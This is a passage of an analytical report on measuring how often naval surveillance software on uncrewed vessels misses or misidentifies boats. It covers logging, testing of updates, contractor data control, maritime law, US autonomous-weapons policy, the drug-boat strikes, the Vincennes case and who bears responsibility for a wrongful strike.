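Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If the software failed to match six of the 72 vessels on both lists, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 109. False alarms also inflate it. A camera near the water measures range poorly, so some wrong matches are likely.

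Comparing radar and camera detections needs no extra equipment if the craft already carries both sensors. But the craft has to store each sensor's detections before the software combines them, and the sensors have to search independently. If the camera only turns towards objects that the radar has found, it can't reveal what the radar missed.

### Checking against AIS, aircraft and satellites

AIS is the easiest outside check, since most surveillance craft already carry a receiver. Every ship that broadcasts its position within range should also appear on radar or camera, and software can list those that don't. However, the ships that must carry AIS are large and easy to detect, so a system that finds 99% of tankers may still miss most skiffs. A false AIS position will also look like a miss, even though the ship was never there. The check is circular if the tracking software used AIS to find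 the ship, so it should count only radar and camera detections.

Aircraft can find boats that do not broadcast. An aircraft looks down from well above the waves, so it is less likely than a second sensor on the same mast to miss the boats that the first sensor missed. This makes the two-list estimate work better. However, flying time is expensive, a patrol covers only a few hours of a deployment that lasts months, and the aircrew may miss boats too.

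A satellite can cover a much larger area in one pass, including places where a navy has no aircraft. But each pass captures only a moment, the next may be hours or days away, and small wooden boats may not show up in the images. Matching detections to the USV's reports also requires accurate times, since a one-minute error could make it seem that the USV missed a fast boat it had reported.

### What a log has to hold

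All these checks depend on what the craft records. A log of reported contacts omits any boat that the software rejected. To explain a miss, an investigator needs at least the following:

| Log entry | What it can explain |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from before the filter | Whether the boat was visible in the recording |
| Software version | Which program processed the data, so that someone can run it again |
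| Thresholds and other settings, with a record of changes | Whether a setting, such as a blanked-out area, removed the boat |
| Confidence scores, including those of rejected detections | How close the software came to reporting the boat |
| Operator actions | What the watchstander saw, approved, rejected or redirected |
| Times from a common clock | The order of events, and which detections belong together |

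Suppose a wooden boat passes an unmanned craft at 03:12 and the camera software gives it a confidence score of 0.46. The threshold is 0.50, so the software sends nothing. With a full log, an investigator can find the rejected detection, look at the image and learn that somebody raised the threshold from 0.40 the week before. The investigator can then rerun the same software on the same recordings at 0.40 to see how many other boats went unreported because of the change and how many false alarms it prevented.

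Storing rejected detections takes little space. A thousand detections a minute, at 200 bytes each, add up to 288 megabytes a day, less than 1% of the video data one camera produces in that time.

The log should also record the condition of the sensors, including any salt on the lens. Operator entries need to include how long a watchstander had a picture open, because an approval after two seconds is weaker evidence than one after two minutes. Recording these times would also help a navy spot automation bias.

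### The system for five destroyers

The US Navy is about to make such records on some of its crewed ships. On October 22, 2026, the Californian software company Applied Intuition announced a contract to put its Intelligent Perception System on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) cites a Breaking Defense figure of $25 million for the contract and says the installation dates are not public.

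The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. It marks them on a display for the bridge, predicts their movements and sounds an alert when one is on a dangerous course. Staff in the combat information center can see the same contacts. The software also creates a machine-readable record of each contact, which the Navy can search for patterns or share between ships. Nexithon Technologies says these records replace handwritten entries in the bridge logbook. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) says only that they are expected to reduce reliance on paper logs.

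A machine-readable record is easier to search and harder to misread than handwriting, but a lookout's entry in a paper log is also evidence from a second observer. If the software writes every entry, anything it misses will also be missing from the log.

The Navy has a good chance to measure those gaps on destroyers, because people aboard still watch the sea. It could compare the lookouts' reports with the software's contacts and apply the two-list formula. The lookouts would have to report before they saw the display, and fog or darkness could still hide the same boat from both the lookouts and the software. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick describes the wider concern from the viewpoint of a ship's second-in-command, who needs sailors to trust the software but "not so much that they stop thinking for themselves".

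The new system grew out of a recording kit called DECK, which Applied Intuition (2026) delivered in March and called the Navy's first large-scale data engine. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026), DECK continuously records thousands of hours of sensor data to train software. John Phelan, then Navy secretary, said it turned ships into "learning systems, not static platforms".

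On the destroyers, software will select useful clips and send them ashore when the satellite link and security conditions allow. Developers will use the clips to retrain the detection software, then send the new version back to the ship. Nexithon Technologies does not explain how the clips will be chosen. If they are chosen because the detection software found a vessel, they will leave out the boats it missed, and developers will have no examples of those misses to use in retraining. Adding some randomly chosen clips to each transmission would reduce this problem.

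### When an update makes a test out of date

Updating software at sea lets a navy fix a known weakness without waiting for a ship to return to port, but the ship may then be running a different version from the one the navy tested.

Retraining changes the numbers a neural network uses to recognise every kind of vessel, so it can improve detection of one kind and worsen detection of another. Suppose the old version missed 10 of 1,000 recorded vessel passages and the new one misses 8. The new version might detect 9 of the 10 that the old one missed but miss 7 that the old one detected. If those 7 are all low wooden boats of the kind smugglers use, the new version is worse at catching smugglers even though it misses fewer vessels overall.

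A test can also take too long to be useful. In water where 10 vessels pass each day, recording 300 passages takes a month. If a new version of the system arrives every month, the navy will finish measuring each version just as it goes out of use.

Testers can partly solve this by running each new version on the same stored sensor recordings before it goes to sea and listing every boat that it newly detects or newly misses. The developers must not have trained the software on those recordings, or the result will look too good. Replaying them also can't test a new camera or show whether a ship's computer is fast enough for the new version. For those checks, the navy would need to send out test boats again.

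Updates can outpace testing. The Navy declared the MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed aircraft that searches the sea, ready for use in July 2023. It has since fielded five newer configurations without testing how effective any of them is in operation, according to *MQ-4C Triton*, by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E judged the July 2023 configuration roughly comparable to an earlier one at collecting images and tracks, but says the effects of the later changes on that mission "are not known".

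Besides the problem with the updates, the Triton had never completed its initial operational test. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton* (2025) criticised the Navy for declaring the aircraft ready before that test, despite deficiencies that could prevent it from carrying out missions.

Years of routine use can produce a great deal of data and still leave the miss rate unknown, because nobody recorded how many targets were there. The Navy fielded two mine-hunting systems in fiscal 2016 without an initial operational test and later gave evaluators data from their use in the fleet. DOT&E found the data "insufficient to make a determination" of whether the equipment worked.

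### When a contractor owns the vessels

A navy can run these checks only if it can get the recordings and settings. When it buys surveillance as a service, the company providing it may own both. Saildrone develops its detection software in-house, and its founder, Richard Jenkins, told SIGNAL Media that half the company's value is in its data. He and Byrne described the filter without saying who sets it, who keeps the material it discards, or how long that material is kept.

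A contractor has good commercial reasons to protect its data and models, and may know the equipment better than any navy reviewer, but its incentives differ from the navy's. False alarms annoy the customer every day, while misses usually go unnoticed. A contractor that raises a threshold to please the watch floor may honestly believe it has improved the service. Paying by days at sea or hours of uptime would not correct this, because a craft can be available all month and still miss half the boats.

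The navy should settle control of the data and software in the contract. The contract could require the company to keep unfiltered data for a fixed period, give the navy a copy, and get approval before changing a threshold or installing an update. The navy should choose the random samples itself. It would not need the company's source code for this, because the company could run its software on recordings the navy supplies and return the results. Storage, access and independent review would add to the price, but a navy that leaves them out of the contract may have to buy them later on the company's terms.

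Even on destroyers it owns, the Navy will need the right to inspect and rerun Applied Intuition's software to find out why the system missed a boat.

### What official testers and auditors have published

Public reports say much more about the management of uncrewed programmes than about how many vessels the systems miss.

DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* describes one of the few official USV tests on the public record. In fiscal 2023, the US Marine Corps tried out five prototypes of a boat meant for reconnaissance and for launching small munitions. The boats were able to travel to a patrol area, fire at simulated targets and steer safely around another vessel. The trial was an early assessment and did not test operational effectiveness. DOT&E put its other observations in a classified report in May 2024, and the public summary contains no detection rate.

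The US Navy's few published figures on autonomy can be hard to interpret. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reports that safety crews disabled the autonomy of large test vessels 13 times in the Pacific. That count is about steering rather than surveillance, and it excludes any problems the crews did not notice.

The U.S. Coast Guard's public conclusions about its 2020 trial were also general. *RDC concludes Low Cost Maritime Domain Awareness Pilot Study* reported that USVs with various sensors might usefully complement the service's aircraft and ships.

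The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has looked mainly at cost and organisation. GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) found that the Navy's $4.3 billion estimate for 21 uncrewed vehicles left out the data repositories and software that their artificial intelligence would need. Without repositories, a navy has nowhere to keep the recordings it needs to check what the machine did not report.

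GAO later interviewed more than 200 officials for a classified audit and published a shorter version as *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). It attributed slow progress to inconsistent leadership and competition with traditional ships. It recommended developing systems in short cycles, with frequent changes based on users' experience. That approach should produce better software sooner, but it creates more versions to test.

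DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers military testing more broadly, judged the testing in 26 system evaluations. It rated the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The shortcomings included a lack of operational testing before early use and differences between the systems tested and those in service. DOT&E recommends testing the hardware and software that the services intend to field. It also plans to work with industry to build diagnostics into software, which could provide some of the log entries that investigators need.

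The annual report has no chapter on a USV. DOT&E stopped overseeing the Marine Corps boat in March 2024, after the Corps ended the prototype programme, and expects to resume when the programme returns in fiscal 2027. The Corps wants the next version to focus on collecting sensor data, so testers could count the vessels it misses.

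## Rules and responsibility when a contact is missed or misidentified

With good records, a navy can find out that its software missed or misidentified a boat, but that doesn't establish that anyone broke a rule. The rules of navigation require every vessel to keep a lookout to avoid collisions, and the rules on force govern attacks. Neither set of rules deals much with a surveillance report that is simply wrong.

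### The duty to keep a lookout

The 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGs) apply to warships and small boats as well as merchant ships. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing", and by any other available means that suit the conditions, to judge the situation and the risk of collision. Under Rule 2, nothing in the regulations excuses a vessel, or its owner, master or crew, from the consequences of failing to follow them.

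Rule 5 doesn't specify whose sight and hearing must be used, or where that person has to be. Some lawyers read it as requiring a result, so that cameras and microphones satisfy it if they do the job at least as well as a sailor on deck, whether the pictures go to software or to a person ashore. Others reply that the drafters assumed a human lookout, and that judging a situation takes more than detecting objects. Remote staff can supply that judgement, but the pictures may reach them late or not at all.

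The result-based reading is more practical, since uncrewed craft are already at sea, but it makes the miss rate a legal matter. Suppose a Voyager runs into a wooden fishing boat that its camera recorded but its software rejected. The Voyager's owner would struggle to argue that the craft had used all available means, because the picture was on board and nobody acted on it. Rule 7 also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information. An empty display may count as scanty information if nobody has measured how many small boats the software misses.

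The UN's shipping agency, the IMO, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. In 2023 an IMO working group agreed that every such ship needs a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. In 2025 the IMO scheduled a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in January 2032.

The code will settle little for naval surveillance because it builds on SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which exempts warships and most cargo ships under 500 gross tons. The code therefore doesn't cover a navy's Seahawk or a ten-metre Voyager, even if a company owns the Voyager. A navy could adopt parts of the code voluntarily, but the collision regulations remain the binding rules.

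Those regulations exist to prevent collisions and don't oblige a navy to notice a smuggler passing eight miles away. The law of the sea does require a ship's master to help people in danger, but only once someone has found them. A crew that sails past a sinking boat breaks that rule, but if software filters the boat out, nobody may have known about it. For a missed contact that causes no collision, the only standard may be the one the navy wrote into its own orders or its contract.

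### Uncrewed vessels and the definition of a warship

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries their external marks, has a commissioned officer in command and has a crew under regular armed forces discipline. The United States hasn't joined the convention but accepts most of it as customary law.

A strict reading of the definition excludes any vessel with nobody aboard. The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2017) reads it more loosely and allows the commander and crew to operate the vessel remotely, such as from shore. But even this reading may not cover a Voyager piloted by Saildrone's civilian employees, because they are not under armed forces discipline.

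A warship has immunity from other states' jurisdiction, as does a ship that a state owns or operates only for non-commercial government work. A contractor's craft has a weaker claim to immunity, which could matter if another country seizes it, as Iranian forces tried to do in 2022.

The definition also affects who may board a suspect vessel. On the high seas, only warships, military aircraft and clearly marked, authorised government craft may stop a foreign vessel, and only on limited grounds, such as suspected piracy or having no nationality. A crewed ship therefore normally follows up a USV's report, and its captain can look at the boat before anyone boards it, a check that is lost when a missile is fired from a distance.

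### What the US rules on autonomous weapons require

The main US policy on autonomy and force is Directive 3000.09, published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by what they leave to the operator:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised system can do the same, but a person can intervene and stop it.
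- A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A "specific target group" could be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class. An operator could therefore select three boats sailing together and leave a semi-autonomous weapon to attack them. A weapon programmed to attack any small boat without AIS would be selecting its own targets, which would make it autonomous.

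Every type of weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible and says the right level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

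Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as a system with nobody in the loop once it is active. The statement also places responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

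Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend a deployed uncrewed vessel against objects such as boats or missiles, which could include a gun on a USV. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case, but the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

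British and NATO policies use similar language. The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a related policy's promise of "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The Cove calls the three policies siblings because they all rest on the same law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. The policies differ more in the procedures, training and records they imply.

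None of this wording specifies how much evidence an officer needs. The Cove gives the example of a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. Staff from an allied country, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours studying the target. A confidence score isn't necessarily a probability, so the commander can't base the decision on that number alone.

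### A track can lead to a strike without being part of a weapon

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. A Voyager carries no weapon, so the directive doesn't cover its detection and tracking software. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets among the tasks such a weapon may automate.

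The directive could therefore cover a tracking program on BlackSea's armed Chaser but not the same program on a Voyager, even if the Voyager's track went to a ship that then fired a missile. The directive would require the Chaser's program, but not the Voyager's, to have realistic testing, data sources that staff can audit, and further tests after changes.

There are sensible reasons for the exclusion. Surveillance pictures have many uses, most of them harmless, and senior officials can't review every radar that might later help someone aim a weapon. Whoever fires also has a duty to check the target. But the directive relies on an operator to select the right target, and an operator who selects a boat based on a false track can exercise the human judgement it requires and still attack the wrong people.

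*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that people still associate an autonomous weapon with a drone or a missile, although software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides what to strike may make the decision that matters. It proposes to define an autonomous weapon system more broadly, as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

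By that definition, surveillance software is not a weapon, since it doesn't engage anything. But CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that only labels a boat, along with many others, such as one that schedules fuel deliveries. The broader wording closes the gap but makes the rule too wide to enforce. CSIS wants the United States to field this software faster, not mainly to restrain it, and considers indefinite caution a risk in itself.

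Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes smaller changes. The Pentagon would clarify where AI planning tools fit and how closely an operator must define a specific target group. In the article's example, a commander approves an attack on a formation of tanks that an aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time a swarm of drones arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack on one of them.

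The problem is familiar at sea, where three suspicious boats may separate and mix with a fishing fleet before a weapon reaches them. A clearer definition would help in that case, but not when a single boat's track number has moved to another boat, because the operator would have selected an individual target, as the rule requires.

The House Armed Services Committee took a more direct approach in its draft defense bill, which would extend the rules to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

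| What the software does | Directive of 2023 | House committee draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks boats from an unarmed USV for general surveillance | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Tracks boats from an unarmed USV to develop targets | Not covered | Covered |
| Tracks a target that an operator has selected, as part of an armed USV's weapon system | Covered | Covered |
| Recommends a strike to a commander but can't launch it | Probably not covered | Covered |

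The House wording depends on what the system is intended for. A navy might buy a USV to count fishing boats and later use its tracks to plan a strike, without anyone deciding that the software's purpose had changed. It would be better for the rule to depend on how the tracks are used. Before a surveillance feed contributed to any decision on force, the navy would have to show it had measured the feed's misses and misidentifications.

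The Senate committee's draft concentrated on records. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require autonomous systems to keep target-selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository included surveillance errors, it could record a swapped track that someone caught before a boarding. The draft would also give more work to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration proposed cutting by two thirds that year.

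Both drafts date from June. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the whole defense bill on December 8, so the June wording shows what each committee wanted rather than what will become law.

General policies on AI could cover some of the same ground. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for all its AI, in weapons or not, to be traceable, reliable and governable. But enforcement looks weak. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials told Government Accountability Office auditors AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely.

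### The revision due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. As of early December, no reliable public report showed that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 version remained the latest published text. The department must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, but that doesn't guarantee prompt publication.

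It is therefore unknown whether a revision would change how the directive treats detection, tracking or identification. In a letter a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could matter for surveillance as a service, because a contractor that raised a detection threshold in mid-patrol would arguably be making such a modification. Whether the change counts as "material" may depend on how many boats go unreported as a result.

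The memorandum is less specific about accountability than some summaries suggest, and it doesn't state who is accountable when a boat is misidentified. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as placing accountability in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The memorandum's clearest sentence on the subject makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy.

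### The strikes on alleged drug boats

Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that they accuse of carrying drugs. According to Barrett, the 66 strikes disclosed by June 22, 2026, killed at least 196 people. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Destroys 70th Suspected Drug Boat* counted the September 19 strike, which killed four, as the 70th made public, so the total by then was at least 200 deaths.

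The Navy's Voyagers patrol the same waters. Neither Barrett, who describes both the strikes and Saildrone's contract, nor The Maritime Executive reports that a Voyager's track led to a strike. The publicly documented interception linked to a Voyager is the October 2025 seizure, which ended in a boarding.

The strikes change the consequences of a wrong identification. The Maritime Executive notes that US forces in the region tend to kill when they can engage only from aircraft, and to detain when a boarding team is present. A boarding team that finds only fish can let the boat go. In the two weeks before the September strike, Marines boarded two fuel boats used by smugglers, removed the crews and then blew up the boats.

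The September strike also shows how little outsiders can check. US Southern Command called the target a "go-fast vessel" and cited confirmed intelligence of smuggling. The Maritime Executive observed that the boat was moving at moderate speed and had a canopy or a cluttered top deck, unlike most go-fast boats. A large secondary explosion followed the strike. These details don't settle whether the identification was right. Smugglers use many kinds of boat, and the intelligence may have been good, but the explosion could have come from fuel, and the strike destroyed much of the evidence.

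The legal dispute starts with whether an armed conflict exists, before any boat is identified. In the autumn of 2025, the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. If that is correct, the military may attack the cartels' fighters and military objectives without first trying to arrest anyone, although it must still do what is feasible to verify each target.

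Critics, including the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, reject this reasoning. They regard drug trafficking as a crime, not an armed attack, and so argue that the rules of policing apply. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, so on this view identifying someone as a smuggler, even with certainty, would not make a strike lawful.

The critics have the stronger case on ordinary smuggling, because carrying cocaine doesn't in itself threaten anyone nearby with imminent death. Better surveillance software can reduce the number of people who die because somebody mistook them for smugglers, but it can't resolve that dispute. Congress has begun to seek more control. *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) reported on December 9 that the latest defense bill included oversight of the campaign against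 the cartels.

### Who can fairly take the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for what they can control and foresee, but neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict everything it will do after training. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a truly autonomous weapon's choices, and meaningless to punish the machine.

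The argument is weaker for tracking software because a navy can measure how often the software swaps two boats' track numbers, even though no one can predict which boats it will confuse. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines without knowing which patients will suffer side effects. The person who deploys the software can answer for accepting its error rate, and if nobody measured that rate, someone can answer for the omission.

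Military lawyers more often argue that responsibility stays with the commander. In its strict legal sense, command responsibility means that superiors can be punished for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits software badly, because software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. But commanders also have duties of their own, such as verifying a target. Navies go further and hold captains answerable for nearly everything aboard their ships. After the USS Fitzgerald's collision in 2017, the US Navy removed the captain from command, although he had been asleep in his cabin when it happened.

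A commander may be unable to check the machine. The Cove describes an officer who must take responsibility for recommendations from software they didn't build or review and can't fully audit. Holding that officer responsible gives commanders a strong reason to demand better evidence, but it does little good if the contract gives them no right to see that evidence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and society, argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for what happened, and so protect the system and its makers, despite having had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

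A 2018 accident in Arizona illustrates her point. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software had reclassified the woman several times and discarded her earlier movements each time, which made its prediction of her path worse. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some blame was justified, but it fell mostly on one person even though investigators also criticised the company's safety practices.

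### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced combat system. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

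The Navy's investigators found from the ship's recorded data that Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly as it climbed along a civilian air route and broadcast a civilian code. Yet crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. An operator also reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up another aircraft on the ground.

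Confusion over track numbers may have made things worse. The ships shared their tracks, and the system replaced the airliner's original number with one from another ship. According to a common reconstruction, the old number then went to a US Navy aircraft many miles away that really was descending. Anyone who asked about the airliner using its old number would have received the Navy aircraft's data instead.

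The responsibility gap hardly applies to this case. Aegis wasn't a learning system and didn't choose the target, and the captain decided to fire. Command responsibility fits better, but it had few consequences. The investigators found that the captain had acted reasonably given what he was told. The only punishment superiors proposed was a letter of censure for the officer coordinating air defence, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped it. In a 1996 settlement, the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

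Elish's account explains part of the outcome. The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed much of the error to stress and to people unconsciously distorting the data. That protected the machine's reputation. But the displays were awkward. The large screens didn't show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing. The official explanation blamed the nearest operators, though they weren't punished.

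The Vincennes case also shows the risk of relying on human approval alone. Several people were involved in the decision, and the correct data were available in the room. A watch floor that receives a false track from a USV may be worse off, because it may have nothing to compare the track with.

### A boat with the wrong track number

In the earlier example, the software swapped the track numbers of two boats at 02:10. Suppose that before the swap, track 41 was a fishing boat and track 42 a suspected smuggler, and that a strike follows instead of a boarding. At 01:40, a supervisor ashore compares a picture of track 42 with a task force's description and approves the match. At 02:50, a commander orders an aircraft to attack track 42, which is now the fishing boat, and the strike kills its crew.

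A swap doesn't prove that the supplier built the tracker badly, since any tracker can make one. The supplier is at fault if it promised that track numbers were reliable, or if it knew that the software recorded uncertainty about a match and left it out of the report, but didn't tell the navy.

American law might protect the supplier anyway. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A company that sells surveillance as a service and chooses its own settings would find it harder to show that the government had approved them.

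The person who set the thresholds decided how far a detection could be from a track's predicted position and still match that track, and perhaps whether the display would warn of a possible swap. Those settings may have been reasonable for counting ships. If that person didn't know anyone would use the tracks for strikes, most of the blame belongs to whoever changed how the tracks were used without ordering new tests.

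Whoever sets the camera's threshold plays a much larger part when a boat is missed. If someone raises the threshold and the software then rejects a boat it would previously have reported, the setting caused the miss, and the watch floor had nothing to approve or reject. Raising the threshold may still have been a sound decision if the navy had measured the extra misses and accepted them. The decision is much harder to defend if a contractor made it to reduce the number of contacts on the display.

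The supervisor is in the position that Elish describes. The log records the supervisor's name, the time and the approval, so an investigator will find the supervisor first. But the approval was correct when the supervisor gave it. Blame would be fair if the supervisor ignored a later warning on the display that the tracks had crossed, or didn't ask for a new picture when the rules required one. It would be unfair if the software showed one unbroken track and the supervisor had three other craft to watch.

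The commander had the last chance to prevent the deaths. The identification was 70 minutes old, and the boat posed no immediate threat to anyone. A new picture would probably have taken minutes. The commander could also have asked how many other boats the target had passed since 01:40. If each close pass carried a 2% chance of a swap, then after ten passes the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

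Few people would call a strike careful if there was almost a one in five chance that the track number had moved to another boat. The true rate depends on the software and the traffic, but a commander who uses tracks to choose targets should know what it is.

The Cove suggests that the commander's legal officer could ask before any such strike whether the unit can verify the target without relying on the AI. In this case the answer would have been no, and a new picture would have shown a fishing boat. The Cove also suggests that the operator should read out the confidence score, the software model and the source of the data, and that a second person should approve the riskiest strikes. The second person would need fresh evidence too, because checking the 01:40 picture again would not show what had changed since it was taken.

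The commander therefore carries most of the responsibility for this strike, along with any senior officers who allowed attacks on such old identifications. If the boat had been heading towards a warship at 40 knots, there might have been no time for a second picture. The commander would then have depended far more on the people who tested the software and decided that its tracks were good enough, and they would have carried more of the responsibility.

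Even so, the commander might not be guilty of a crime. Killing civilians through an honest mistake isn't usually a war crime, because most war crimes require intent or something close to it. The state can still be responsible for what its forces did and owe compensation. To claim it, the fishermen's families would have to know which boat the commander meant to hit, and the evidence would be in the navy's or the contractor's log.
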